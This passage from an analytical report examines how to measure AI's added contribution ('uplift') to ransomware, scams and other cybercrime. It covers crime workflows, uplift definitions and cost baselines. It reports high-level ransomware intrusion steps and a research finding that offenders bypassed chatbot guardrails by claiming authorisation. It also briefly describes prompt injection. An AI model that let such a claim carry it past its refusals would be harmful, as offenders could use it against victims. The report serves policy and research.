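# Measuring how much AI tools add to financially motivated cybercrime

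## How cybercrime makes money, and why its growth is hard to explain

Cybercrime targets computers and data, or uses computers and phones to reach victims. Financially motivated cybercrime consists of fraud, extortion and theft for profit, and excludes espionage and sabotage. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, offenders have had easy access to generative AI, which is software that produces text, code, images or speech on request. Governments, police forces and AI companies want to know how much crime this has added. This addition is usually called uplift, meaning the difference between what offenders achieve with AI tools and what they would have achieved without them. Estimating uplift requires some knowledge of how the crimes work, because a tool that speeds up one stage of a crime adds little if a different stage limits how much crime offenders can commit.

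### Two classes of crime

Cybercrime has no agreed definition. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses a classification from the US National Academies with two main classes. Cyber-dependent crime is crime against machines and data, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Cyber-enabled fraud (the report's term is "cyber-assisted") is an older kind of crime carried out through computers or phones, such as an investment or romance scam.

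Crimes in each class can lead to crimes in the other. Thieves break into companies, steal personal data and sell it to people who use it to defraud individuals, so a loss that a bank records as fraud may have begun with a hack. The classification also sorts crimes by method and target and ignores motive, so totals based on it include some state espionage and political hacking, which are not done for profit.

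### A ransomware attack from start to finish

LockBit, a ransomware group active since about 2019, gives an unusually clear view of the business because someone hacked its management panel in May 2025 and published the database. The database covers a little over four months, from December 2024 to April 2025. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) used it in *Inside LockBit* to reconstruct how the group attacks, negotiates and gets paid.

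Operators write the ransomware and run the site where victims pay. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the rival group Conti, describes operators as typically salaried staff who also recruit and advertise. Operators lease the software to affiliates, who carry out the intrusions in exchange for a share of the ransom. Affiliates can buy access to a company's network from an initial access broker, who specialises in breaking in and selling that access. Affiliates who break in themselves look for remote-access services exposed to the internet, or log in with passwords that other criminals have stolen.

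Once inside, the affiliate installs widely available intrusion tools, extracts administrators' passwords from memory, and uses the company's own management system to switch off its antivirus software and delete backup copies. The affiliate then surveys the network, spreads from machine to machine, and copies selected files to cloud storage. Threatening to publish these files puts pressure even on a victim who can restore everything from backups. Finally, the ransomware encrypts the company's files and leaves a ransom note.

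The victim and the affiliate bargain in a chat window on the group's site. Castaño and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages by meaning and found a stable routine: demands, a free test decryption of a few files, haggling, threats, and instructions for unlocking the files. Affiliates prepare by reading the data they have stolen. One cited a victim's insurance contract, and another cited a victim's bank balance. Some victims hire a professional negotiator, and *Showing the Receipts* (2024) lists negotiators among the standard parties to a ransom payment.

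Payment is mostly in Bitcoin, and the split is visible on the public ledger. The researchers found 19 active payment addresses in the chats. From 16 of them, between 19% and 20% of the money went to an address that the group apparently kept for itself, and the remaining 80% or so presumably went to the affiliate. In seven cases the researchers traced the larger share to one of two collecting addresses at known cryptocurrency exchanges, where offenders can swap coins for ordinary money, a step called the cash-out.

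### An investment scam from start to finish

*An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) traces romance-baiting scams to two older frauds that they combine, the fake romance and the fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of how these scams work from the inside, based on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held higher positions, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

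A scam company typically rents space in a guarded compound in Southeast Asia, where the compound's managers provide food and lodging and arrange protection from local authorities. The company buys much of what else it needs. Interviewees described identities that sold for $70 to $100 each and a ready-made copy of a trading website that sold for a little over $200.

The researchers call the first stage the hook. Workers send opening messages in bulk, often a text supposedly meant for someone else or a message from a dating profile. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams, lists other channels, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, WhatsApp, Telegram and unsolicited phone calls. In the first few conversations, the worker collects the target's age, job, family situation and investment experience, and the team drops anyone who seems poor or sceptical. They invite promising targets to continue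 on an encrypted app, where the original platform's fraud checks can't monitor the conversation.

In the second stage, called the line, a worker follows a script and plays an invented character, chatting with the target daily for weeks or months. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, which was chosen because most men would not ask about it in detail. The worker gradually brings up investing, as friendly advice.

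Senior staff run the third stage, the sinker. They bring the victim onto the fake trading site, show early gains, and often allow a small real withdrawal to build confidence. Then they press for larger sums. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, they invent fees and freeze accounts until the victim runs out of savings or patience. The launderers move the proceeds through long chains of cryptocurrency transactions.

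In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, which consist of typed, scripted conversation, the sort of work a chatbot can do. Whether automating it would raise the division's takings depends on which stage limits total output. If the company runs short of people to chat, AI could raise output a lot. If it runs short of skilled closers or safe ways to launder money, more conversations would only add to the backlog at those stages. Insiders also said that one reason the work wasn't fully automated was that trafficked labour still cost less than automated access to a commercial AI model.

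### Crime as a service

LockBit's affiliates and the scam companies both use some tools and services that others provide. Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools, access, labour and laundering to other offenders, and it long predates generative AI. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018) explains its appeal by listing what a spammer would otherwise have to arrange alone: mailing lists, a way to send the emails, shop websites, hosting, domain names, delivery of the goods, card payments and customer service.

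*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how the cybercrime market developed. In the 1980s a small number of skilled enthusiasts wrote their own tools. Later, sellers offered tools to people who could barely operate them, and a trade in customer support developed alongside the sales. Eventually, selling the finished result, including both tool and labour, paid better than selling the tool alone. The stages of a crime became separate industries, some staffed by low-waged workers with almost no technical skill.

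Ransomware followed the same course. According to *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), the first reports of ransomware for rent date from 2016, and the model became widespread in 2019. A leaked Conti manual taught novices how to break into company networks. LockBit sold entry to a lower tier of its affiliate programme for $777, and its panel labelled 62 of 75 users "newbie". The label may only mean that they were new to the panel, since at least seven users seem to have been affiliates before. Even so, a group that recruits this way does not depend on expert programmers.

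Other research supports this. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) cites work by Van Wegberg and colleagues showing that plug-and-play services substantially lower the technical barrier to entry. It also cites Akyazi's eleven-year study of the site Hack Forums, which found that supply and demand remained stable even after police closed major marketplaces.

A beginner in 2021 could already get a phishing page, a fraud script or working malware without writing any of it, and most did, because pre-made material was cheap and other people had tested it. Hughes and colleagues describe most cybercrime as resting on such components, and say the harder part of growing a criminal business is the dull logistical work of administration, managing customers and cashing out. The contribution of a chatbot that writes a convincing phishing email in 2026 should therefore be judged against the templates that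 people have been passing around for years.

### Causes of growth that have nothing to do with AI

Cybercrime had many reasons to grow after 2019 that were unrelated to chatbots. People moved more of their lives online, and did so faster during the pandemic lockdowns of 2020 and 2021. A scammer on another continent can reach someone who banks, dates and looks for work on a phone, and a company whose staff work from home has more remote-access services that an intruder can try to break into.

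Getting paid also became easier. Cryptocurrency lets a victim send a large sum abroad without a bank that could refuse or reverse the payment. Ransomware gangs depend on it, and romance-baiting scams use it both to lure victims and to collect their money. Instant bank transfers made the proceeds of ordinary fraud easier to collect too. Brazil launched its Pix system in November 2020, and the US Federal Reserve launched FedNow in July 2023. When a transfer settles in seconds, the bank has little time to stop it, and the fraudster can move the money through several accounts before the victim suspects anything.

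The supply of labour grew with the scam compounds. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites across Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and think there are many more. Traffickers lure people with false job offers, and the companies use debts and violence to hold them in the compounds. Another thousand captive workers would produce more conversations and more victims without any change in technology.

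Policing can push the numbers either way. Operation Cronos, an international police action, seized the infrastructure of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80%, but the group relaunched. Affiliates also move between groups. One victim in the leaked chats had been hacked by a different group, RansomHub, but ended up negotiating with LockBit because the affiliate had switched groups and taken the stolen data along. A collapse in one group's income may therefore be a poor guide to ransomware as a whole, and a real police success could hide an increase due to AI in the same year.

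Cybercrime is also hard to count. Most information about it comes from victims who report it, and many never do. A publicity campaign or a simpler complaint form can raise recorded losses while crime stays level. Official categories change too. In 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, the US Congress passed the Better Cybercrime Metrics Act to improve cybercrime statistics.

### What AI tools can do for an offender in late 2026

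Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and at larger scale, but not to change their goals much (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

- A chatbot answers typed requests, and an offender can use one to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies to a victim in a language the offender does not speak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes among its cases of criminals misusing the company's Claude models a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users.

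- A coding assistant reads the files of a software project, writes new code and corrects its own errors, so an offender can describe a malicious program and have most of it built. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, examined prompt logs from offenders' own machines and found that novices ended up with crude tools that technically worked, while skilled users built sophisticated ones.

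- An AI agent is a model running in a loop with access to other software, so that it can scan a network, try a known weakness, read the result and choose its next step with nobody typing. Agents of this kind work faster and more cheaply than human attackers but exploit no new weaknesses, according to an NCSC post on which Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November.

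Sources disagree on how much guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests) hinder offenders. In Biasini's logs they hardly mattered, and telling the model "I'm allowed to do this" was usually enough to get past them. Hughes and colleagues, who studied underground forums, saw encouraging signs that guardrails hold back some new forms of harm. Both may be right, because the logs come from people who kept using the tools, and offenders who met a refusal and went back to a ready-made script would leave little trace in them.

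### The measurement problem

AI tools spread among offenders while payments, labour, policing and reporting were also changing. Suppose reported scam losses in a country rise by half between 2022 and 2025. Over the same period, its banks introduce instant transfers, scam compounds abroad take on more workers, and the police open an online complaint form. AI might account for most of the rise or none of it. It might even have added more to losses than the total rise, if arrests reduced them at the same time.

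The AI tools also changed. An offender "using AI" in 2023 was mostly typing questions into a chatbot, whereas Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers in November 2026 moving to groups of agents that act on their own. An average effect of AI over the whole period would therefore combine very different uses of it.

Counting crimes in which AI played some part does not settle the matter either. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT in their operations, but those operations were already making money with scripts that workers copied and pasted. The latest figures on hacking have the same weakness. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet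 observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. That rise does not show how many of the attackers would have got in anyway with older tools and a few more days' work, or how much money they took.

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that data on cybercrime losses are too incomplete to directly detect a gradual AI-driven increase. They estimate the annual cost at about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an increase of one fifth would fall well within the uncertainty.

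## Defining the quantity to be estimated

Researchers and AI companies use the word "uplift" for several different quantities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that compare people with and without AI help, lists some conflicting uses. The research institute RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that AI might give bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses it, but has applied it to the improvement from one version of a model to the next. The word also suggests a gain, but an AI tool can leave its user slower or worse off, so an estimate must allow for negative values.

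Anyone measuring what AI has added to cybercrime has to choose a quantity before choosing a method, because the same tool can double one quantity and leave another unchanged.

### Losses as a sum

For a single type of crime, yearly losses equal the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss per success. Adding up the types gives total losses, L:

L = Σ (attempts × success rate × loss per success)

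Uplift is the proportional change in L against the counterfactual, the world in which offenders had no AI tools:

uplift = (L with AI − L without AI) ÷ L without AI

Suppose fraudsters send a million messages, one in a thousand succeeds, and each victim loses $2,000, for a total loss of $2 million. If AI raises the number of messages by 20%, the success rate by 10% and the loss per victim by 5%, total losses rise by 39%, because the three effects multiply. But if AI doubles the number of messages and people grow so wary that the success rate halves, losses stay at $2 million, even though a researcher who counted messages would report a 100% increase.

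Other researchers break the total down differently. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply the average cost of an incident by the number of potential victims and the rate at which they become victims. This suits surveys, which can record whether people lost money but can't count failed attempts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of offenders by the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per attack.

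Murray and colleagues also define three narrower kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, and volume uplift is the same ratio for the number of attacks. Neither ratio includes the money lost per attack. Target uplift describes cases where AI lets offenders go after larger and better-defended victims, and they give no simple equation for it. In the loss formula, targeting larger victims would raise the loss per success and might lower the success rate.

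AI can also add a new crime type to the sum. Lukosiute and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of an AI service by hiding instructions in material it will read.

### One offender, one crime type, all losses

A scam worker who uses a chatbot to hold twice as many conversations has an uplift of 100% in conversations, but the scam company's income may rise by less if there is a bottleneck elsewhere in the scam. Losses from that type of scam also depend on how many companies use chatbots and whether they take victims from each other. The effect on total losses depends on the share that comes from that type of scam. If AI raises losses from job scams by half, and job scams make up 4% of all losses, total losses rise by 2%.

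Policy thresholds usually refer to the total cost that AI adds. Lukosiute and colleagues use a baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime costs and calculate that AI would have to raise it by 20% to add $100 billion, an amount that some AI companies' safety policies have treated as catastrophic. A rise of 0.2% would add $1 billion, the threshold in California's AI safety law SB 53. An experiment on individual hackers can't show whether AI has crossed either threshold without much further calculation.

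Even detailed models of single crimes are hard to combine into a total. Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios, two of which concern sabotage and one espionage. They had to narrow each scenario to make it accurate, and concluded that covering most of the world's cyber risk would take many more. Their uplift figures also assume that every offender in a scenario makes full use of AI and that guardrails don't hinder them. These assumptions are reasonable for estimating what AI could add, but what it has added so far also depends on how many offenders have adopted it.

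### What the offender would have used instead

Suppose a fraudster needs 20 hours to build a phishing page from scratch, eight hours with a search engine, two hours with last year's AI model, and one hour with a ready-made kit. With a new AI model, the job takes one hour. That is 20 times as fast as working from scratch, eight times as fast as using a search engine, and twice as fast as using last year's model, but no faster than using the kit.

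Most offenders already rely on ready-made material, so that is usually the right baseline for measuring what AI tools add. The improvement over this baseline is the marginal uplift. Comparing AI tools with no tools is especially misleading for novices. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with pre-made scripts.

A company deciding whether to release a new model may reasonably compare it with last year's, since offenders can already use the old one. But small increases that each look harmless can add up unnoticed. If five successive models each raise losses by 8% over the one before, losses rise by 47% in total.

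Safety policies don't always distinguish between these comparisons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which refers to "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The developer's framework describes tests that compare a group with the model to a group without it. Unless the second group can use those other public tools, the test overstates the uplift that the threshold describes. The review also criticizes the developer for not specifying how much uplift is "material".

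The comparison also needs a date, because kits would have kept improving after 2022 even if nobody had released a chatbot. An estimate for 2026 should therefore compare against the tools offenders would have had that year without AI. Murray and colleagues built their baseline largely from figures for the previous two or three years, when they believe offenders had not yet widely adopted AI. Subtracting such a baseline from 2026 losses would also attribute to AI the effects of everything else that had changed since.

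Finally, a world in which only offenders lack AI differs from one in which nobody has it. Some romance scammers told forum members that they were losing victims because lonely people now talk to chatbots instead. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that layoffs caused by AI may push skilled developers into fraud, and that this could matter more than the tools themselves. Neither effect comes from offenders using AI, so uplift as defined here excludes them, but both would show up in crime statistics.

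### Displacement between offenders

If one scammer uses AI to reach a victim before a rival does, the first scammer gains but total losses stay the same. Net uplift is gross uplift minus such displacement.

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, argue that displacement in phishing can be more than complete, meaning that a new phisher can reduce what others take by more than the newcomer steals. They borrow a model from the economics of fishing and treat the money phishers can reach as a stock that refills slowly, like fish. Each theft removes some of it and may also make the victim more careful with what is left. No one can keep new phishers out, so people keep joining until phishing pays no better than their other work options. By then, their total effort may have passed the level that brings in the most money.

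In a simple version of their curve, cheaper tools can raise or lower phishers' total takings, depending on how much effort already goes into phishing. Let e be total phishing effort as a fraction of the effort that would empty the pool, and let total takings be proportional to e(1 − e). Each unit of effort then earns 1 − e, and people keep joining until this equals the cost of a unit, c, so total takings settle at c(1 − c). If AI cuts c from 0.4 to 0.3, effort rises by 17% and takings fall by 12.5%. If AI cuts c from 0.7 to 0.6, effort rises by a third and takings rise by 14%.

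Herley and Florêncio believed that phishing was past the peak, so they read the growing volume of phishing emails as a sign of failure. Their evidence was thin, because they did not estimate the size of the pool and relied partly on a remark by PayPal's security chief that phishing was not among the company's top five loss threats. AI might also enlarge the pool by letting scammers work in new languages or fool people who would have spotted a clumsy message. Still, the model is a good reason to distrust any estimate that assumes more attacks mean more losses.

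Recent forum posts show signs of the same process. Hughes and colleagues report that since January 2026, AI-assisted coding has become a baseline that everyone shares, and that members announce finished projects and then complain that they can't make money from them. An early adopter may have gained a real advantage that disappeared once competitors had the same tool.

### Newcomers and existing offenders

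AI can raise the number of attempts by helping existing offenders make more of them or by bringing in new offenders. Volume uplift, as Murray and colleagues define it, combines these two effects. Measuring each effect requires different evidence. A study of working scammers can show whether AI makes them faster, but it will miss people who became scammers because of AI.

Newcomers also make percentage increases hard to use. If novices never attempted a certain attack before AI, their baseline is zero and any increase is infinite as a percentage. Murray and colleagues note that a researcher then has to justify an absolute number of attackers and attempts, rather than estimate a change in an existing number. The estimate also depends on what the newcomers would have done without AI. A person who uses a chatbot to write a first phishing page, but would otherwise have bought a kit the same week,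 adds nothing to the total.

### Defenders' use of AI

Banks, email providers and security firms also use AI, and net uplift includes the effect of that use. If offenders' AI raises attempts by 12% while defenders' AI cuts the success rate by 10%, losses rise by less than 1%. If defenders' AI cut the success rate by 11% instead, net uplift would be negative.

Murray and colleagues leave AI-driven improvements in defence out of their models because they think attackers probably adopt AI faster, so their results are closer to gross uplift. Lukosiute and colleagues think the net effect of AI could even be beneficial, but expect the benefits to be uneven because large companies and rich countries do most of the spending on security. The average effect could be small even if small firms and hospitals suffer heavy losses. Lukosiute and colleagues also count defence spending as part of the cost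 of cybercrime, so their total can rise even when criminals steal no more than before.

The more useful figure depends on the decision. A company considering stricter guardrails for suspicious users mostly needs the gross figure, since defenders would keep their access. A government that wants to know whether its citizens are worse off needs the net figure.

### Why the share of crimes involving AI is not uplift

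Suppose 100 offenders each commit one crime a month, and every crime causes the same loss. Thirty of them start using AI in every crime and become 40% more productive, so together they commit 42 crimes a month instead of 30. The total for all 100 offenders depends on how many of the 12 extra crimes replace crimes that the other 70 would have committed.

| Extra crimes taken from rivals | Crimes with AI | Crimes without AI | Total | Uplift | Share involving AI |
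|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 70 | 112 | 12% | 38% |
| Half | 42 | 64 | 106 | 6% | 40% |
| All | 42 | 58 | 100 | 0% | 42% |

In the middle row, about 40% of crimes involved AI, but AI raised the total by only 6%. As displacement increases, uplift falls and the share of crimes involving AI rises. That share would be 30% even if AI had not made anyone more productive, for instance if adopters used it only to correct their spelling.

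Comparing the two groups of offenders does not solve the problem. In the middle row, those with AI commit 1.4 crimes each and those without commit 0.91, so AI users look 53% more productive, although their real gain is 40% and the total number of crimes has risen by 6%. In practice, adopters may also have been more skilled or motivated to begin with, which would widen the gap. But if AI users share their templates with other offenders, those offenders improve too and the gap shrinks.

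A perfect count of AI-involved crimes would at least put an upper limit on the uplift. In the middle row, AI was involved in 42 crimes and not in the other 64, so it could have added at most 42 crimes, an uplift of 66%. The limit is not much help here because it is so far above the true uplift of 6%.

The share can also understate the uplift. A victim usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a message, and a buyer may not know that a coding assistant built a phishing kit. If investigators recognise AI in only one in ten of the 42 crimes, they will record a share of 4%, below the true uplift of 6%.

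Newcomers can make the rise in crime larger than the share of crimes involving AI, even when detection is perfect. Suppose 100 existing offenders continue without AI, and ten people who could not commit crimes without AI join them. If all 110 offenders commit one crime a month, crime rises by 10% and AI is involved in 9% of it. If the newcomers' victims also lose three times as much as usual, losses rise by 30%, while the share of crimes involving AI is still 9%. A study of only the original offenders would find no uplift.

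### A checklist for reading claims

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to name the population, the AI tool and the comparison in a study's title. Few claims about cybercrime are that specific, so readers often have to look for those details.

- Outcome: does the figure describe time saved, attempts, successful crimes or money lost? If it describes money, does it include the cost of defence, and does it cover one crime type or all of them?

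- Comparison: what would the offenders have used otherwise? "Without AI" could mean no tools, a search engine, a kit or an older model.

- Population: does the figure apply to novices, skilled offenders or everyone, and does it include people who took up crime because of AI? Results from volunteers in an experiment may not hold for either group of offenders.

- Period: when did the researchers collect the data, and had rivals and defenders had time to adapt? Early adopters' gains may not last.

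- Model generation: which AI system did people use, and could it only answer questions or also act on its own?

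## Setting the baseline from estimates of what cybercrime costs

Stating AI's contribution in dollars requires a baseline, which is what cybercrime would cost without AI. Nobody can observe that for 2026, so researchers start from estimates of what cybercrime costs now or cost a few years ago. They use the size of the estimate to convert a percentage uplift into dollars, and they use its changes from year to year to look for an unexpected rise that might be due to AI. An estimate that is ten times too low every year still tracks percentage changes accurately.

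### What counts as a cost

*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson and colleagues, 2012), the first systematic study of the subject, separates what criminals earn, what victims lose directly, indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and what everyone spends on defence. These amounts can differ by orders of magnitude. One network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. Anderson and colleagues declined to add their figures into one total because they expected people to quote it without the caveats.

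A follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because total payments had grown faster. A baseline for AI uplift needs the same adjustment, because growth in online commerce is enough to explain losses that rise at the same rate.

Lukosiute and colleagues count direct losses, the cost of responding to incidents, and defence spending. They leave out indirect costs such as lost sales and damaged reputations, which take a lot of judgement to estimate. They reviewed 27 estimates, seven as published and 20 that they calculated from other people's data. Earlier figures ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. The security firm eSentire gives a figure near the top of that range, $9.5 trillion for 2024, but publishes no method.

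### Scaling up complaints

American victims can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, known as IC3. To get from their complaints to a global cost, an analyst takes the reported losses, divides by the share of losses that people report, and scales the result from the United States to the world. Lukosiute and colleagues do this for 2024 with a reporting rate of 10% and the ratio of world GDP to US GDP:

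$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 = $631 billion

The 10% comes from a head of IC3, who said that complaints represented 10% to 12% of US victims in 2016. Nobody knows what the official based this on. With 12%, the estimate of global losses falls to $526 billion. Using 10% instead of 12% therefore raises the estimate by 20%, as much as the AI effect that would cross the $100 billion threshold.

The share of victims who report is also a poor guide to the share of losses reported, because people who lose a lot have more reason to complain. According to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025), about 256,000 of the nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024 involved an actual loss. That works out at an average of roughly $65,000 each. Multiplying reported losses by ten assumes that victims who didn't report lost as much on average, which is unlikely. If victims had reported 90% of losses,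 the global figure would be only $70 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues call that rate extreme, but treat $70 billion to $630 billion as the plausible range for direct losses.

The complaints have other faults that scaling cannot fix. Security Point Break (2026) reported that IC3 received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of just $32.3 million. The FBI warns that many of these victims leave out the cost of downtime and repairs. Ransomware therefore makes up less than 0.2% of total reported losses and could double while barely changing the total. Reported losses can also be too high, because some victims get their money back. The FBI's recovery team froze $679 million in 2025, equal to about 3% of reported losses.

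### Asking a random sample

Victimisation surveys avoid the reporting problem by asking a random sample of people or firms whether they were victims and what they lost. This works well for common, small losses but badly when a few victims lose most of the money, because the estimated average loss then depends on whether the sample happens to include one of them.

*Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how badly a single answer can distort a survey's estimate of cybercrime losses. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people stands for 200 million adults, so each answer represents 200,000 people. If one person claims a $50,000 loss, that answer alone adds $10 billion to the national estimate. The claim might be a typing error, an exaggeration or a misunderstanding of the question. Such errors do not cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss to balance them.

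#### Losses to individuals

For individuals' losses, Lukosiute and colleagues rely on Breen, Herley and Redmiles (2022), who surveyed about 10,000 American adults on six types of cybercrime in the summer of 2020. Multiplying the share of victims by the mean loss for each type and adding the results gives an expected loss of $49 per adult per year. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of this, although only 1.1% of respondents, or around 110 people, had lost money to it. One respondent claiming a loss of $100,000 would add $10 per adult and raise the estimate by 20%.

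The six crimes are only part of the total, so the researchers divide by the share of cybercrime that the six represent. They also adjust for inflation (1.25), multiply by 267 million US adults, and scale to the world (3.8). Their table of inputs lists a share of 14%, but the formula printed beneath it uses 30%:

- With 30%: $49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 = $207 billion

- With 14%: $49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.14 × 267 million × 3.8 = $444 billion

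The table gives $240 billion, which matches neither, and the researchers round to $200 billion in their final estimate. If 14% replaces 30%, estimated losses to individuals more than double, and the estimate for all cybercrime rises 47%, from about $507 billion to $744 billion. This one unresolved input therefore changes the total by more than twice the 20% effect that the baseline should help to detect.

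Neither share is clearly right. The 30% comes from FBI complaints for 2019, close to the date of the survey, so it gives an estimate of losses around 2020. The 14% comes from complaints for 2024, after investment scams had grown, and using it assumes that losses from the six surveyed crimes only kept pace with inflation in between. Both shares also count complaints rather than dollars. In the FBI list of the costliest crimes of 2025, investment fraud accounts for $8.6 billion, and three of the six surveyed types are not in the top ten. Together, the six could have made up at most about 8% of reported losses. Using that share would push the estimate well above $444 billion, but the result would probably be too high because the FBI's dollar totals are skewed towards victims with large losses.

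Doyle and Moschetta, in *Tracking the unseen*, cite an independent estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance that worldwide scam losses in 2024–25 exceeded $442 billion. This is almost exactly the 14% result, but the two estimates cover different crimes, so the match may be a coincidence and doesn't settle which result is right.

#### Losses to businesses

For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues use a yearly survey run by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the 2025 edition, 43% of firms had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered harm such as stolen money or lost files. The firms that suffered harm put the average cost of their worst breach at £8,260. Multiplying the three numbers gives £568, or about $726, per firm. The researchers then scale this up four times:

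- by 3, to include breaches other than the worst one

- by 1.4 million, the number of UK businesses with employees

- by 1.8, to add the public sector

- by 32, to go from the UK economy to the world's

The result is $176 billion, which they round to $200 billion. The factor of 3 is their own judgement, and they say they are highly uncertain about it. By their rough count, firms that noticed any attacks averaged about 20 a year. The global figure would be $59 billion if only the worst attack cost anything, and nearly $1.2 trillion if all 20 cost as much as the worst.

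The estimate also depends on which average from the survey is used. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) gives a mean cost of £3,550 for firms whose worst breach cost them anything, including firms that had none of the listed harms but spent staff time on the problem. If about half of the firms with a breach had some cost, as in the following year's survey, the average for all firms is roughly £760, a third higher than the £568 estimate.

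The outlier problem is worse for firms than for individuals, because firms vary so much in size. Fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees gave cost figures in the 2025 survey, and that category includes companies with over 100,000 staff. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 169 firms that suffered harm gave a cost for their worst breach. The median was £560, and 5% reported £15,000 or more. If one of 169 equally weighted firms reported £1 million, the mean would rise by about £5,900. Applying the same four multipliers to that increase would add $126 billion to the global estimate.

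DSIT stopped publishing mean costs in the latest edition because they are highly skewed and have a large sampling error. The decision is sound, but it means nobody can repeat the business calculation with newer published figures.

### Following payments and counting scam workers

Blockchain analysts estimate victims' losses by identifying cryptocurrency addresses that belong to offenders and adding up the money those addresses receive. This method doesn't rely on victims to remember or report their losses. But it misses payments to addresses that nobody has linked to a crime, as well as everything victims pay by card or bank transfer. It can also overcount, because some of the money reaching an offender's address may have nothing to do with crime.

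The totals also change after publication. Chainalysis first estimated that illicit cryptocurrency addresses of all kinds received $24.2 billion in 2023, then raised the figure to $46.1 billion a year later as it identified more such addresses. The latest year's total therefore tends to look too low beside those of earlier years, which could hide an increase due to AI.

Another estimate comes from multiplying the number of workers in scam centres by what each one brings in. The United States Institute of Peace estimated $63.9 billion a year, assuming that each worker brings in $350 a day. Lukosiute and colleagues could not find a source for the $350, so they tried two other ways of estimating revenue per worker, assuming between 370,000 and 500,000 workers. Former workers described sales quotas of $25,000 to $50,000 a month, which imply $111 billion to $300 billion a year, but bosses may set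 quotas that few workers meet. The prices at which gangs ransom or sell workers imply between $0.7 billion and $35 billion a year, if a price reflects what a worker will earn over about a year. The researchers suspect that the true figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion.

### Modelling what could be lost

Economic models start from the value of companies' assets and income, estimate how much of that value attackers could damage, and add the effects on suppliers and customers. RAND published three such models in 2018, and Lukosiute and colleagues explain why the models' results differ so much.

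| RAND model | Main data | Direct costs | Total costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 50 Dutch companies | $275 billion | $799 billion |
| 2 | 4,447 listed companies | $3.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion |
| 3 | About 900 recorded incidents | $6.6 trillion | $22.5 trillion |

The first two models don't include the probability of an attack, so they estimate companies' potential rather than actual losses. The second also treats every asset as exposed, including assets such as cornfields. The third applies the share of revenue that companies lost in recorded incidents to whole industries, as though every company had suffered a serious attack. The resulting $22.5 trillion would be about 22% of world GDP. RAND's researchers were exploring possible exposure, not measuring actual losses, so none of the three totals can serve as a baseline for uplift.

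### How far to trust the $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues add up $200 billion for individuals, $200 billion for businesses and $100 billion for defence. For the defence figure, they start from three market research firms' estimates of global security spending in 2024, which range from $155 billion to $244 billion. They take about $200 billion as the midpoint and leave out half of it, because they assume that half pays for responding to incidents, which the business figure already includes.

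Their 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion expresses how unsure they are after weighing all this, not a margin of error calculated from sample sizes. A tenfold range seems about right, given how much a single input can change the result.

Uncertainty about the baseline also affects the policy thresholds. The 20% rise that would add $100 billion and the 2% rise that would add $10 billion both assume a baseline of $500 billion. If the baseline is $100 billion, AI would have to double costs to add $100 billion, while if it is $1 trillion, a 10% rise would be enough. Even a perfect measurement showing 15% uplift would therefore not establish whether AI had added $100 billion.

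### When a biased series can still show change

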